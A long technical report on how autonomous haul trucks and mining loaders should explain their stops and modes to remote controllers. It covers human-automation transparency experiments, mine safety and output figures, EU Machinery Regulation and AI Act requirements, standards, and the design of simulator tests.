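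Wright (2016) reports both experiments in the dissertation *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*. In the second, participants also received information about hazards on the suggested route, and giving reasons for a suggestion had little effect on how often they wrongly accepted it. Showing the age of the report again seemed to encourage people to accept suggestions too readily. But participants who knew more about both routes rejected more suggestions overall, whichever message they saw, so information about the route can matter as much as information about the software.

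A mine can still show the age of its data despite these results, but "Grip tested 4 hours ago" leaves the controller to work out what that means for a truck on the ramp. "Grip test out of date, trucks limited to 30 km/h" also states the consequence.

### Supervising a machine that acts by itself

Controllers accept or reject advice, but much of their work is watching machines that have already decided what to do. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments and groups them by the participants' task. Participants responded to proposals in six experiments, supervised a system and intervened when necessary in five, and only monitored a system in six.

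The review found promising effects on situation awareness and performance when people responded to proposals or supervised a system. Only two experiments found an increase in workload. The results were less encouraging for people who only monitored a machine, and several of these experiments found no improvement in situation awareness.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 45 students monitored a simulated ground robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the robot's current status, a second also saw the conditions that affected its route, and a third saw its projected status and uncertainty as well. The groups didn't differ significantly in situation awareness or workload. Trust increased during the experiment only in the group that saw the conditions without the projections.

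According to Bhaskara, participants in a later experiment with a similar robot had better situation awareness when the display included the robot's reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when it also included uncertainty. Two studies of much the same task therefore had conflicting results on predicted outcomes, and in neither was the fullest display best for situation awareness.

The strongest evidence from an industrial setting comes from nuclear power. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports three experiments in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the controls of a whole plant. The participants were licensed control-room operators who already knew the plant.

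In two of the experiments, the displays explained the automation of individual components. One design showed automatic activity next to the equipment it affected, and another added spoken messages. Operators found the work less complex, responded to faults faster, detected problems better and achieved their goals more often. They rated their own situation awareness higher with spoken messages that covered both what had failed and why, but not with messages that left out the reason.

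In the third experiment, software started up the whole plant by itself while operators monitored it and intervened when necessary. Some operators had two extra displays showing the software's current step, past actions and alerts. The displays didn't improve their situation awareness, reduce their workload or help them achieve their goals. Operators who had them also detected fewer problems in the plant and checked system information less.

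The operators may have watched the software instead of the plant, although van de Merwe and colleagues' account of the experiment doesn't establish this. The experiment also differed from the other two in several ways at once, including the kind of automation and where the information appeared. Even so, it is the closest of the three to running a driverless fleet, and its result favours putting the reason for a stop next to the truck on the map over adding another screen about the dispatch software.

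Some more positive evidence comes from ship navigators. In an experiment in van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, 34 navigators supervised a system that steers ships away from collisions. The displays, which navigators had helped develop in workshops, showed the system's reasoning in layers. Transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload, and van de Merwe concludes that it is an important condition for safe supervision.

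A navigator has to work out what an autonomous ship has detected, how it will turn and whether to intervene. Supervising a haul truck is much more like this than like choosing between two vehicles. But the navigators were learning about traffic at sea, where a collision usually takes minutes to develop. Someone driving towards a turning truck may have only a few seconds to react.

### What the combined results show

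Several researchers have statistically combined studies to test whether transparency improves operator performance. Rajabiyazdi, whose work on the subject includes a 2023 thesis at the University of Toronto, combined ten studies and couldn't conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The results were consistent with both a useful average benefit and no benefit.

The Western Australian analysis of six experiments is more positive but narrower in scope. One research group ran all six, with much the same vehicles, scores and displays. This similarity makes the combined result more precise, but it does not show that the benefit would appear in a different job.

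*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) is another statistical review. The Western Australian researchers cite it, among other reviews, as evidence that transparency supports more accurate use of automation.

These conclusions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between kinds of transparency. Showing operators a reason relevant to a particular decision can help them, while a bar chart of a robot's resources may not change what they do. A mine couldn't apply an average of these effects to its own screens.

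The best-supported conclusion is that relevant reasons help people accept good advice, often without adding to their workload. The evidence that reasons help people catch mistakes is mixed. Little evidence supports the assumption that projections, uncertainty or the age of a report will be useful just because they are true.

### Would the results hold in a haulage control room?

Of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, 12 used people who weren't experienced in the job they were simulating, such as students, and some had as few as 10 participants. A student who has just learned what the symbols mean may gain a lot from an explanation that an experienced controller would find obvious. But the controller may also notice that the reason given for a stop is suspicious, because the truck is on a ramp where that problem never happens. Inexperience could therefore make an explanation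 seem more or less useful than it would be at a mine.

The sessions were also much shorter than a controller's shift. Most of the Western Australian experiments lasted about two and a half hours, including training and breaks. In their first experiment, Wright and colleagues excluded three people who fell asleep. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a mine's results also depend on how its controllers perform when they are tired.

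Experiments usually give participants one decision at a time, with two possible answers. Participants know when a decision is due, and in Wright and colleagues' experiment the simulation paused while they made it. A controller supervising 25 trucks first has to notice which one needs attention, and can then look at a camera, call a driver or send someone to check. An explanation might help most by prompting one of these checks, but an experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" can't measure this.

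The biggest difference is probably how often the automation is wrong. Mercado and colleagues' aid gave wrong advice in more than a third of missions, and even the most reliable aid in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment gave wrong information or advice in a tenth. If a controller at a mine deals with 30 stops an hour and one stop reason in 1,000 is wrong, the controller would see a wrong reason about once every three 12-hour shifts. If people check less as automation becomes more reliable, the laboratory results probably overestimate how often that controller would catch the mistake.

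Participants in the Western Australian experiments also learned after each mission whether they had been right, which controllers often don't. If the screen gives dust as the cause and the controller releases the truck without incident, the object might still have been a rock that the truck happened to miss. After hundreds of uneventful releases, a controller can come to trust an explanation that nobody has checked.

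People facing real danger might be more careful than students who stand to lose part of a small bonus. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) offers some support for this, finding that people checked advice more and rejected more of the wrong advice when mistakes carried a larger penalty. The 2025 experiment that labelled missions as high risk used the same kind of penalty but found no effect on accuracy. Neither experiment tested the pressure of a growing queue of trucks, which might push a controller to accept the software's explanation quickly.

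In laboratory experiments, the screen usually showed participants everything they needed to find a mistake. The map showed the storm that the aid had missed, and the commander had sent a message that the fog had cleared. A remote controller can't see whether there is a rock on the ramp. The screen needs to show evidence from a source other than the detector behind the stop reason, such as a live camera picture or a report from someone on the ramp, to give the controller a similar chance of noticing that the reason is wrong.

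## Effects on safety and productivity at working sites

Working mines avoid many weaknesses of laboratory experiments because experienced people supervise real machines through whole shifts. But when a mine introduces driverless trucks, it also keeps the trucks running through meal breaks, retrains staff and installs new screens, as well as taking people out of the cabs. Most published figures compare operations before and after all these changes, or automated sites with manned ones, so they measure the effect of automation as a whole. To measure the effect of better information, a mine would have to compare people supervising the same machines with different displays.

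### Truck incidents at Jimblebar

The most detailed safety figures come from BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* used a safety database to track the mine's switch from manned to driverless trucks between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. Haul truck incidents fell by 91%, from 589 to 51 per million hours driven.

In the same paper, manned trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours over the whole period and driverless trucks averaged 866, only about 11% fewer. These averages are inconsistent with the yearly rates, which never exceed 858, because an overall average can't be higher than every yearly rate. The yearly rates must use different hours or counts from the averages, so the 91% figure warrants some caution.

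The kinds of incident changed more clearly than the incident rate. Manned trucks had 136 driver injuries, while driverless trucks had three injuries to technicians. Using the hours implied by the averages, injuries fell from about 230 per million truck hours to six. Better displays can't explain much of this fall, because removing the driver prevents injuries such as a hurt back when an excavator drops a rock into the tray.

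Driverless trucks had other problems, including 190 lane breaches and 135 "proximity detections", in which a truck detected a possible collision with another machine. Human drivers who pass too close to each other may never report it, so the comparison of rates could be unfair to the driverless trucks. However, the researchers found many driverless incidents only by widening their search, because staff had recorded them as "financial" rather than "safety". Counting only safety incidents would have made the driverless trucks look better than they were.

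In some of the incidents, a truck detected a bank of earth that nobody had surveyed into the digital map, so the path could look clear to a technician. Someone then overrode the detection, and the truck reversed over the bank. A message such as "Lidar detects a bank that isn't on the map" might have prevented this.

The paper's list of hazards gives a rough idea of how many incidents better information could have affected. Unsurveyed material, mistakes in locking areas, and people unaware of a truck account for 33 of the 432 driverless incidents, or 8%. Adding clean-up machines, whose operators were sometimes surprised by a new truck lane, raises the share to 23%, and adding road conditions as well raises it to 50%. These are upper limits, since a controller who knows a road is wet may still slow the trucks too late.

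### Other safety comparisons

Several other BHP figures are easy to confuse with the 91%. *Automation data is making work safer, smarter and faster* (BHP, 2021) reports an 80% reduction in heavy-vehicle safety incidents at Jimblebar. BHP's Brandon Craig, quoted in International Mining, reported 75% fewer collisions there than at the company's non-autonomous mines. *Laura Tyler at World Mining Congress 2023* (Tyler, 2023) reports 90% fewer potentially fatal vehicle near-misses at Jimblebar and Newman, another BHP mine.

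All three figures come from BHP, and each counts different events. Craig also mentioned an anti-collision programme for mobile equipment, so driverless trucks weren't the only safety measure. Collisions also continued, including the collision in heavy rain at Jimblebar in March 2019, after the period covered by the 91% figure.

Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 collision near-misses per million truck hours at its sites with driverless trucks, compared with 2.76 at its sites where people drove them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite this tenfold difference as evidence that automation lowers collision risk. Automation probably does lower the risk, but most of the driverless sites were in Australia, so differences in roads, training or reporting may explain part of the gap.

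Reported safety rates also depend heavily on which events are counted. Jimblebar's driverless trucks had over 3,000 times as many incidents per hour as Rio Tinto's had near-misses, but the two figures count very different events, so the gap doesn't mean Rio Tinto's trucks were thousands of times safer.

### Why output rises

Output figures have similar problems. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues collected several, and *Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* cites productivity gains of up to 30% for surface mines. The baselines are often vague, so the last column of this table gives the most likely one.

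| Machines | Reported gain | Who reported it | Probable baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto haul trucks | 13% higher productivity | An earlier study cited in the mine planning review | Conventional trucks |
| BHP drills | 25% higher productivity, maintenance costs down by over 40% | BHP | Manned drills |
| Drills at KGHM's Robinson mine | 37% faster drilling | A presentation about the mine | Manned drilling |
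| Dozers at Lake Vermont | 25% higher utilisation | Thiess, a mining contractor | Dozers with operators on board |
| Loaders at Northparkes | 23% more tonnes per day | Researchers and the mine's project manager | Production before automation |

Much of the productivity gain from autonomy seems to come from longer working hours. At Anglo American's Los Bronces mine, a drill operator's one-hour lunch break could take two hours because the canteen was about 30 minutes away. If nobody takes over during the break, a manned drill works ten hours of a 12-hour shift. An autonomous drill that runs for all 12 hours works 20% longer, and this gain doesn't depend on what its supervisor's screen shows.

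The truck figures fit this explanation too. In 2017, each of Rio Tinto's driverless trucks worked 700 hours longer than a manned truck. If we assume a manned truck worked 5,500 hours a year, the increase would be about 13%, matching the reported productivity gain. The two figures may not cover the same trucks, but longer hours could plausibly account for the whole gain.

Operators who fill the buckets of underground loaders by remote control pick up smaller loads on average than drivers in the cab, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. Total production is still higher because the loaders keep working through blasting and shift changes. A better view of the bucket might help remote operators pick up somewhat larger loads, but an overall production figure wouldn't show whether it had.

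At Lake Vermont, the dozer system automated some decisions, and the mine changed its production schedule to use the extra machine time. Published successes may give too favourable a picture, because some mines gave up on semi-autonomous loaders and others needed several attempts.

### The Northparkes loaders

The closest thing to evidence about a change in information comes from Northparkes, a copper and gold mine in New South Wales. The mine had tried various forms of remote control and automation since 1998 and began installing its current system in 2010. *Mining automation human-systems integration* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2017) describes what happened, based on a site visit and interviews with operators, safety staff and the project manager.

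Three operators ran the underground loaders from a control room on the surface. Each had one screen for the overall system, another for the loaders' locations and assignments, and a third with video and a diagram of the loader in its surroundings. The operators kept a list of problems and a "wish list" of improvements. The manufacturer had staff at the mine, so designers heard about problems quickly.

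Loaders were hitting the tunnel walls while operators filled buckets by remote control. The loaders already had laser scanners for driving themselves, and somebody suggested using them during remote control too. The diagram then changed colour to show the distance to the walls. The designers also made the loader brake automatically before it hit a wall.

Wheel slip damaged the wheels and was harder to notice from the control room. The designers added a sensor so that the wheels in the diagram changed colour when the real ones slipped. Pressing the bucket too hard on the ground lifted the front wheels and made them slip. One operator also used the shaking of the camera as an accidental cue that the bucket was low enough.

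Other changes removed information, including the engineers' fault messages mentioned earlier. Operators had needed to acknowledge each message, and they became so used to doing this that at least once an operator failed to react to a critical error. Operators could also listen to a microphone on each loader, but they left the sound off because they found it more annoying than useful.

Crews made many staffing decisions themselves, including assigning three loaders per person instead of four. Some crews trained everyone to run the loaders, while others used specialists. Some gave each operator three specific loaders, while others let any operator control any loader.

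### What the Northparkes case can prove

The case is good evidence that operators can identify the information they need and unnecessary alarms. The missed critical error also shows that too many messages can be dangerous at a working mine, although nobody knows how often such errors were missed.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues give no counts of wall strikes, damaged wheels or missed alarms before and after the changes, so it is unclear how much the new displays helped. The effect of the wall colours is particularly hard to assess because they came with automatic braking, which could have prevented strikes even if operators ignored the colours. The effect of the wheel-slip display would be easier to isolate, since the operator still had to react.

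The researchers attribute the 23% increase in daily tonnes to working through shift changes and blasting. The loaders could have done this with the old display, so the increase doesn't show that the new display improved productivity. The choice of three loaders per person was based on a judgement about fatigue rather than a measured optimum.

One of the researchers managed the loader automation project, which gave the team detailed knowledge of the system. That role, and the study's aim of explaining a success, may have made problems less prominent. The loaders also worked in an area closed to other people and vehicles, so the case can't show whether a display would help a driver meeting a haul truck at an intersection.

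### How information could raise or lower output

Faster recovery is the easiest benefit to estimate. In the earlier queue model, a clear stop reason reduced average stopped time from 4.1 to 1.8 minutes per 50 minutes of running, so each truck would spend about 4% more time running. That would be valuable to a mine but easy to miss within an overall gain of 13% or 37%. It would also add little to production if the excavators or the crusher were already working at full capacity.

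A record of stop reasons could also help reduce false stops, which would improve safety as well as output. The trucks at Jimblebar couldn't distinguish tumbleweed from a road divider, and some slid out of their lanes after suddenly detecting an object. If the record showed ten stops for tumbleweed at one bend, a crew would have a reason to clear the plants there, although the record wouldn't improve the detector itself.

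An operator at Northparkes could set a lower speed limit on a worn stretch of road, but can't feel the bumps from a control room. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that remote supervisors may let loaders drive fast enough to need more unplanned repairs. A display that marked rough stretches could reduce these repairs, although the loaders would take longer to reach the dump.

The same information could help supervisors decide when to remove a speed limit. Suppose a mine slows trucks from 45 to 30 km/h on a wet two-kilometre ramp, and the limit stays in place for three hours after the ramp has dried. Each trip along the ramp takes 80 seconds longer. If 25 trucks each use the ramp twice an hour, the mine loses more than three truck-hours for no benefit.

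But information can also slow work down. Controllers have to read it, and an unfamiliar stop reason may lead them to send someone to check a truck that would have resumed safely on its own. Extra confirmation steps slow every release. More accurate grip warnings may reduce output because trucks slow down more often, but the mine should accept that loss if the roads are slippery.

New messages also compete with old ones. Burgess-Limerick's *Human systems integration for preventing vehicle interaction* describes visits to sites that used collision-awareness systems. Nuisance alarms were frequent, the alarms had no order of priority, and dispatch alerts and radio conversations competed for drivers' attention. In such a cab, a driver could be slower to notice a useful new message if no others were removed.

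### A rollout that would measure the effect

Total production figures can't separate these effects. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 converted trucks at Australia's Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes. That shows the trucks can work at a large scale, but evaluating a display requires knowing the number, causes and lengths of stops.

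Accidents are too rare to be the main measure at one mine. At the near-miss rate Rio Tinto reported for driverless sites, a fleet of 25 trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, would have about one near-miss every 25 years. But if each truck needs help every 50 minutes, the same fleet would make about 20,000 requests in four weeks of continuous operation.

A mine could use these requests to test a new display by introducing it to one crew at a time. This example has four crews and five periods of four weeks each.

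| Crew | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | New | New | New | New |
| B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

The mine should choose the order at random, so that the keenest crew doesn't automatically go first. Researchers can then compare each crew with itself before the change and with the other crews in the same weeks. The second comparison matters because a dry month could shorten stops for everyone. All crews should work a similar mix of day and night shifts in each period.

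Assigning the display to individual trucks wouldn't make sense, because one controller supervises many of them. Switching the display on and off each week would be risky, since a controller could misread a mode label that had just changed back. With the staged rollout, each crew's display changes only once.

The rollout would work like this:

1. The mine fixes known dangers for everyone first. It shouldn't keep a misleading mode label on some screens just to have a comparison.
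2. During the first four weeks, it checks that the log records when each truck stopped, when somebody responded and when the truck moved again.
3. It introduces the new display to one crew at a time, and trains each crew just before its change. Results from a crew's first week stay separate because people are still learning.
4. It keeps the number of trucks per controller and the truck software the same throughout. If an urgent update is necessary, every crew gets it at once.
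5. Someone who doesn't know which display a crew had reviews a sample of stops and decides whether each was necessary and whether the crew handled it safely.

The main measure should be the time trucks spend stopped per 100 hours of operation. Average recovery time alone could mislead, because preventing many short stops would leave mostly long ones and raise the average, even though trucks were stopped for less time overall. The mine should also record tonnes moved, repairs, unnecessary speed limits, and how tired controllers feel.

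Recovery has to be safe as well as quick. The operators in the 2019 boarding incident were trying to get stopped trucks moving again. The mine should therefore count every time someone approaches a truck in exception mode or a controller releases one without the required checks. It could also test controllers in a simulator by giving them some wrong stop reasons, since the laboratory experiments suggest that clear reasons don't reliably help people catch mistakes.

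The effects of automatic controls need to be measured separately from the effects of explanations. A mine like Northparkes could install automatic braking on every loader first, then introduce the wall colours one crew at a time. The log would then record how often the automatic braking activated. If it activated less often per bucket after a crew got the colours, the operators were probably using the colours to stay away from the walls.

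Even 20,000 requests wouldn't make the result certain, because they would come from only four crews. The crews could receive the display in 24 possible orders. If it had no effect, the actual order would still have a 1 in 24 chance of fitting the results better than any other. A company with several mines could get a much clearer answer by including crews from all of them. It could also see whether a display that helps on dry, open roads still helps on wet ramps with poor radio coverage.

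## Legal requirements, standards and the testing of interfaces

Manufacturers that sell driverless machines in the European Union will soon have to meet legal minimums for what those machines communicate. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. A correction changed the date from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Industry groups asked for the rules on AI and cybersecurity to be postponed. In April, the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) recorded that the European Commission foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity rules, and a July amendment left the January date unchanged.

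The regulation covers machines when they are first sold or put into service in the EU, so it does not apply at an Australian or Chinese mine, although it may affect the screens there if manufacturers use one design worldwide. It excludes seagoing ships, road vehicles and farm tractors that have their own approval laws. A driverless tractor may therefore be exempt, but a haul truck built only for mines is covered.

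Existing trucks don't have to change. But a company that converts a manned truck to driverless operation may be making a "substantial modification", in which case it has to assess the truck's safety as a manufacturer would.

### "What it is going to do and why"

The closest thing to a legal duty to explain is section 1.1.6(g) of the regulation's Annex III, which lists the safety requirements for design. Where relevant, certain machines must communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, such as "what [the machine] is going to do and why".

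This duty is one of several ergonomic principles that designers must take into account when reducing operators' fatigue and stress, so preventing collisions isn't its stated purpose. It is also limited to planned actions, which clearly include "Will resume when the grader leaves" but may not include "Stopped for the grader", because that message explains something that has already happened.

The regulation defines "operators" as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. This includes a technician about to board a truck, but apparently not the driver of an oncoming water cart.

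The largest gap concerns the software. The duty covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", a phrase that the regulation doesn't define and that can be read in at least two ways.

| Software | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as "stop for objects over 0.3 m" | Not covered | Not covered |
| Neural network trained before sale, then left unchanged | Not covered | May be covered |
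| Model that keeps learning at the mine | Covered | Covered |

*Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, published by the certification company Intertek, favours the broad reading, arguing that a trained model can respond flexibly to new inputs even if its parameters no longer change. The preamble to the European Union regulation doesn't settle the question. It contrasts self-evolving systems with software "incapable of learning or evolving" that is programmed only for certain automated functions, and an unchanging neural network doesn't fit neatly into either group. The passage also concerns who must assess the software, not what the machine must explain.

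The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation may eventually help, though it won't be legally binding. In April, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. By 11 November, the Commission's experts had approved four chapters, but those on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were unfinished, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

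Software that follows fixed rules falls outside the duty under both readings, although it is the easiest kind to explain. On a truck with a learned detector and a rule-based planner, the duty might cover the detector's part in a stop but not the planner's. A mine can avoid this problem if its purchase contract requires every stopped truck to show its mode, the reason for the stop and what must happen before it can move again, whichever kind of software stopped it.

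Other parts of Annex III apply to fixed-rule machines as well. The return of a lost communication link must not create a hazardous situation, and the machine must not start unexpectedly. These requirements come close to describing the 2023 accident at Goonyella, where a truck reversed towards an excavator when communications came back. The word "unexpectedly" is open to some interpretation, because a restart that the software's designers planned can still surprise a person who has just left the cab.

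### What the supervisor must be able to see and do

Section 3.2.4 covers all autonomous mobile machinery "where relevant", whether or not the software learns. The section is new, as are the regulation's definitions of a supervisor and a supervisory function, according to a list of changes from the European standards body CEN. Each of the section's specific requirements leaves a practical question unanswered.

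| Requirement | Open question |
|---|---|
| Information gives a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning | Does a complete view include the reason for a stop? |
| Alerts cover unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention | How early must the alert come? |
| The supervisor can only start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position and state | Is assigning a truck to a crusher a supervisory command? |
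| These commands work only when the supervisor can see the machine's area and its protective devices are operational | Can the supervisor stop a truck when its camera fails? |
| The machine can't operate when the supervisory function is inactive | Must somebody be at the screen the whole time? |

A view of a stopped truck is hardly complete if it doesn't show what would let the truck move again, because the supervisor can't tell whether it is about to move. A manufacturer could still argue that "operation" means only the current state. The buyer and manufacturer should settle this in the contract before the truck is delivered.

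The limit on commands is awkward for a haulage control room, where controllers spend much of the shift assigning trucks and changing their routes. Dispatch is probably separate from supervision, but the regulation gives no guidance on software that puts both on the same screen.

The rule about seeing the area, if read literally, would block the stop command along with the others when a camera fails. That can't be the intention, because the regulation elsewhere requires the emergency stop to be available at all times. A sensible design would block starting and moving when the picture is lost but keep every stop command working.

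The regulation also requires the machine to perform its own safety functions even when a supervisor gives it an order. This requirement seems incompatible with the remote tipping command described earlier, which overrode the truck.

### A complete view without constant watching

The same annex directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Nobody could properly watch live video from 25 trucks for a 12-hour shift, even if it gave a complete view.

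The definition of a supervisory function helps reconcile the two duties. It describes "remote non permanent surveillance" by a device that provides information or alerts. On this reading, the software has to monitor the machines continuously, while the supervisor can look away. The information must be complete whenever the supervisor looks, and the software must alert the supervisor when something needs intervention.

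One way to test this is to have a controller deal with one truck for ten minutes, then allow 30 seconds to find out what has changed elsewhere. If the controller can't do this without opening a window for each truck, the view is not complete in practice. The 30-second limit is a suggestion, as the regulation gives no figure.

This does little for the field crew, because Section 3.2.4 covers the supervisor and doesn't require a site awareness display for the drivers of manned vehicles. Annex III does require autonomous machines to work in an enclosed, protected zone, to detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. This follows the regulation's general order of priorities, in which designers first eliminate hazards, then add protective measures, and then inform people about the remaining risks.

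### Decision records that supervisors may never see

The regulation requires two kinds of record, and neither is meant for the control room.

| Record | Machines covered | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All machines within the regulation | Five years after the upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | Self-evolving machines designed for varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

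In both cases, the record is kept "exclusively" to show a national authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. Neither a controller who wants to know why a truck stopped nor an injured worker has a right to see it. The fixed-rule gap applies here too, because a truck without self-evolving software doesn't need the decision record.

The word "exclusively" probably limits only how the compulsory record may be used, so a mine could ask the manufacturer for a separate operating log for its controllers, engineers and investigators. One year may also be too short a time to keep the record. The Western Australian regulator published its full report on the December 2019 boarding incident in 2021. Investigators would normally copy the data early, but if a mine noticed a pattern of near misses only after 18 months, the records of the first decisions would be gone.

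The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and provide that information at all times in an easily accessible form. If a mine's control-room screen shows the software version beside each truck, a controller can check whether two trucks that behave differently are running different software.

### How the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act has its own requirements for high-risk systems, including logs, information for users and human oversight. These would have applied directly to AI that performs safety functions in machinery, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to another section of the Act's list of product laws. Only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly to these machines, not including those on transparency and oversight. The consolidated Machinery Regulation of May 2026 predates this change and doesn't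 include it.

The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III that reflect those in the AI Act, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a new driverless truck must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing rules, which use the term "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the move concerning because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to do. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* summarises the argument in favour, which is that a manufacturer shouldn't in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Both points are reasonable, and much depends on what the Commission writes. The AI Act requires designers to help overseers understand a system's limits and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.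 Annex III has no equivalent requirement about over-reliance, so copying the AI Act's faithfully into it would be an improvement.

The AI Act articles that the Commission must reflect do not include the one that requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For machinery, the number of trucks per controller and the controller's training will therefore remain mostly a matter for workplace safety law.

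The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) link high-risk status to a system's relevance to safety and to whether the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Under the July amendment, AI intended solely for user assistance or performance optimisation doesn't fulfil a safety function. A language model that answers a controller's questions about stopped trucks could count as user assistance. But the amended definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, and a false answer such as "Truck 7 won't move" could put someone in danger. A manufacturer should treat such an assistant as safety-related whenever people use its answers to decide whether to approach a machine.

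### International standards and Australian guidance

Laws of this kind set goals, and standards usually supply the detail. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows a standard the Commission has officially recognised for this purpose is presumed to comply. The European Commission minutes describe a review of about 670 machinery standards and record concerns that the standards only partly cover the new requirements on AI and cybersecurity.

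| Document | Machines | What it adds | Main weakness for interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 17757 | Autonomous earth-moving and mining machines | A definition of situation awareness, among wider safety requirements | Treats anticipating what comes next as optional |
| ISO 18497-1 | Automated farm machinery and tractors | Design principles and a shared vocabulary | Written for farms, where one person may do every job |
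| Draft ISO 25366 | Not limited here to one vehicle type | Verification of human factors | Still a draft, so its requirements may change |
| Western Australian code of practice | Autonomous machines at mines | Modes, safe states, known limits and the risks of remote restarts | Leaves the design and testing of screens largely to mines and suppliers |
| New South Wales guideline | Autonomous machines at mines | The loss of what drivers saw, heard, felt and smelled | Gives no pass mark for replacing that information |

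A buyer who relies on ISO 17757 should therefore specify anticipation as a requirement in its own right.

The Australian documents complement the EU regulation because they cover how a mine runs its machines, while the regulation mostly covers how manufacturers build them. A truck that meets every European design rule can still be dangerous at a mine that doesn't record where its technicians are working, and the Australian guidance is of little help if the supplier's screen can't show the technicians' locations.

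Human-systems integration aims to join the two by treating staffing, training, equipment design, safety and health as parts of one problem from the purchase onwards. For example, if testing shows that controllers need 90 seconds to interpret a certain type of stop, the mine can change the display, train people or reduce the number of trucks per controller. The mine has far more choice before it signs the contract than after the trucks arrive.

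### Finding out what to test

A task analysis breaks a job into steps and records what a person needs to know at each one. For a technician boarding a stopped truck, it might look like this:

1. The technician calls the control room and names the truck.
2. The controller finds the truck's mode and the reason it stopped.
3. The controller suspends the truck and waits until the truck itself reports suspended mode.
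4. The controller gives permission to approach.
5. The technician checks that the truck's lights agree, then boards.

For each step, the analyst notes where the information comes from, how long the step can take and what happens if the information is wrong or missing. The analyst should do this with working controllers and technicians, because the written procedure may leave out shortcuts that everybody uses. Even this short list shows where the software needs a record of the technician's job, which the controller could enter at step 4.

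In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend, analysts check every command for the same four ways in which it could be dangerous.

| Possibility | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a necessary command | The controller doesn't suspend truck 7 before the technician arrives |
| Somebody gives a dangerous command | A worker deactivates the light vehicle that is holding truck 7 in place |
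| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The controller permits boarding before the truck reports suspended mode |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The next controller releases the truck while the technician is still on board |

The analysts then ask what could lead a sensible person to do each of these things. They turn each answer into a requirement and a scenario in which to test it. One such requirement is the warning suggested earlier for anyone about to deactivate a vehicle.

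### Simulator trials and false information

In a simulator, researchers can measure what people know by pausing the scene at an unannounced moment, blanking the screens and asking questions. "What mode is truck 7 in?" tests perception, "What is holding it?" tests understanding, and "What happens if the light vehicle leaves?" tests anticipation. The researchers then check the answers against the simulator's log.

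The method partly tests memory, and a good controller may not memorise the modes of 25 trucks when the screen shows them. Testers should therefore ask some questions with the screen on and measure how quickly the controller finds the answer. Pauses can also hint that something is wrong, so testers should pause at ordinary moments too.

Trials also need to include faulty information, such as a wrong stop reason, a frozen position, a missing command confirmation from a truck, or a group alarm that includes one unrelated truck. Each fault should appear among many normal cases so that controllers don't start checking everything.

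### A worked test: two stopped trucks

This test is based on the December 2019 boarding incident. Twenty-four controllers each supervise 25 simulated trucks for an hour, with a routine request about every two minutes. They don't know which events the test is about.

1. Two light vehicles lose their radio link, and their safety bubbles hold trucks 7 and 9 in exception mode. The screen shows the correct reason.
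2. A caller wrongly reports that the trucks have lost their own link. Technicians are on the way and will arrive in three minutes.
3. For 12 of the controllers, the simulation pauses and they answer questions about several trucks, including these two. The other 12 continue without a pause, so that the researchers can see whether the questions themselves changed what people did.
4. When the controller suspends the trucks, truck 7 confirms but truck 9 loses its link before it can respond.
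5. A second caller asks to deactivate the last light vehicle.
6. Twenty minutes later, another truck stops for a rock. The screen gives the reason as dust, but the camera shows the rock.

The mine has to set the criteria before it sees any results. These are illustrative.

| Measure | Pass |
|---|---|
| Controller lets a technician approach truck 9 before it confirms suspended mode | Never |
| Controller agrees to deactivate the last light vehicle before both trucks confirm | Never |
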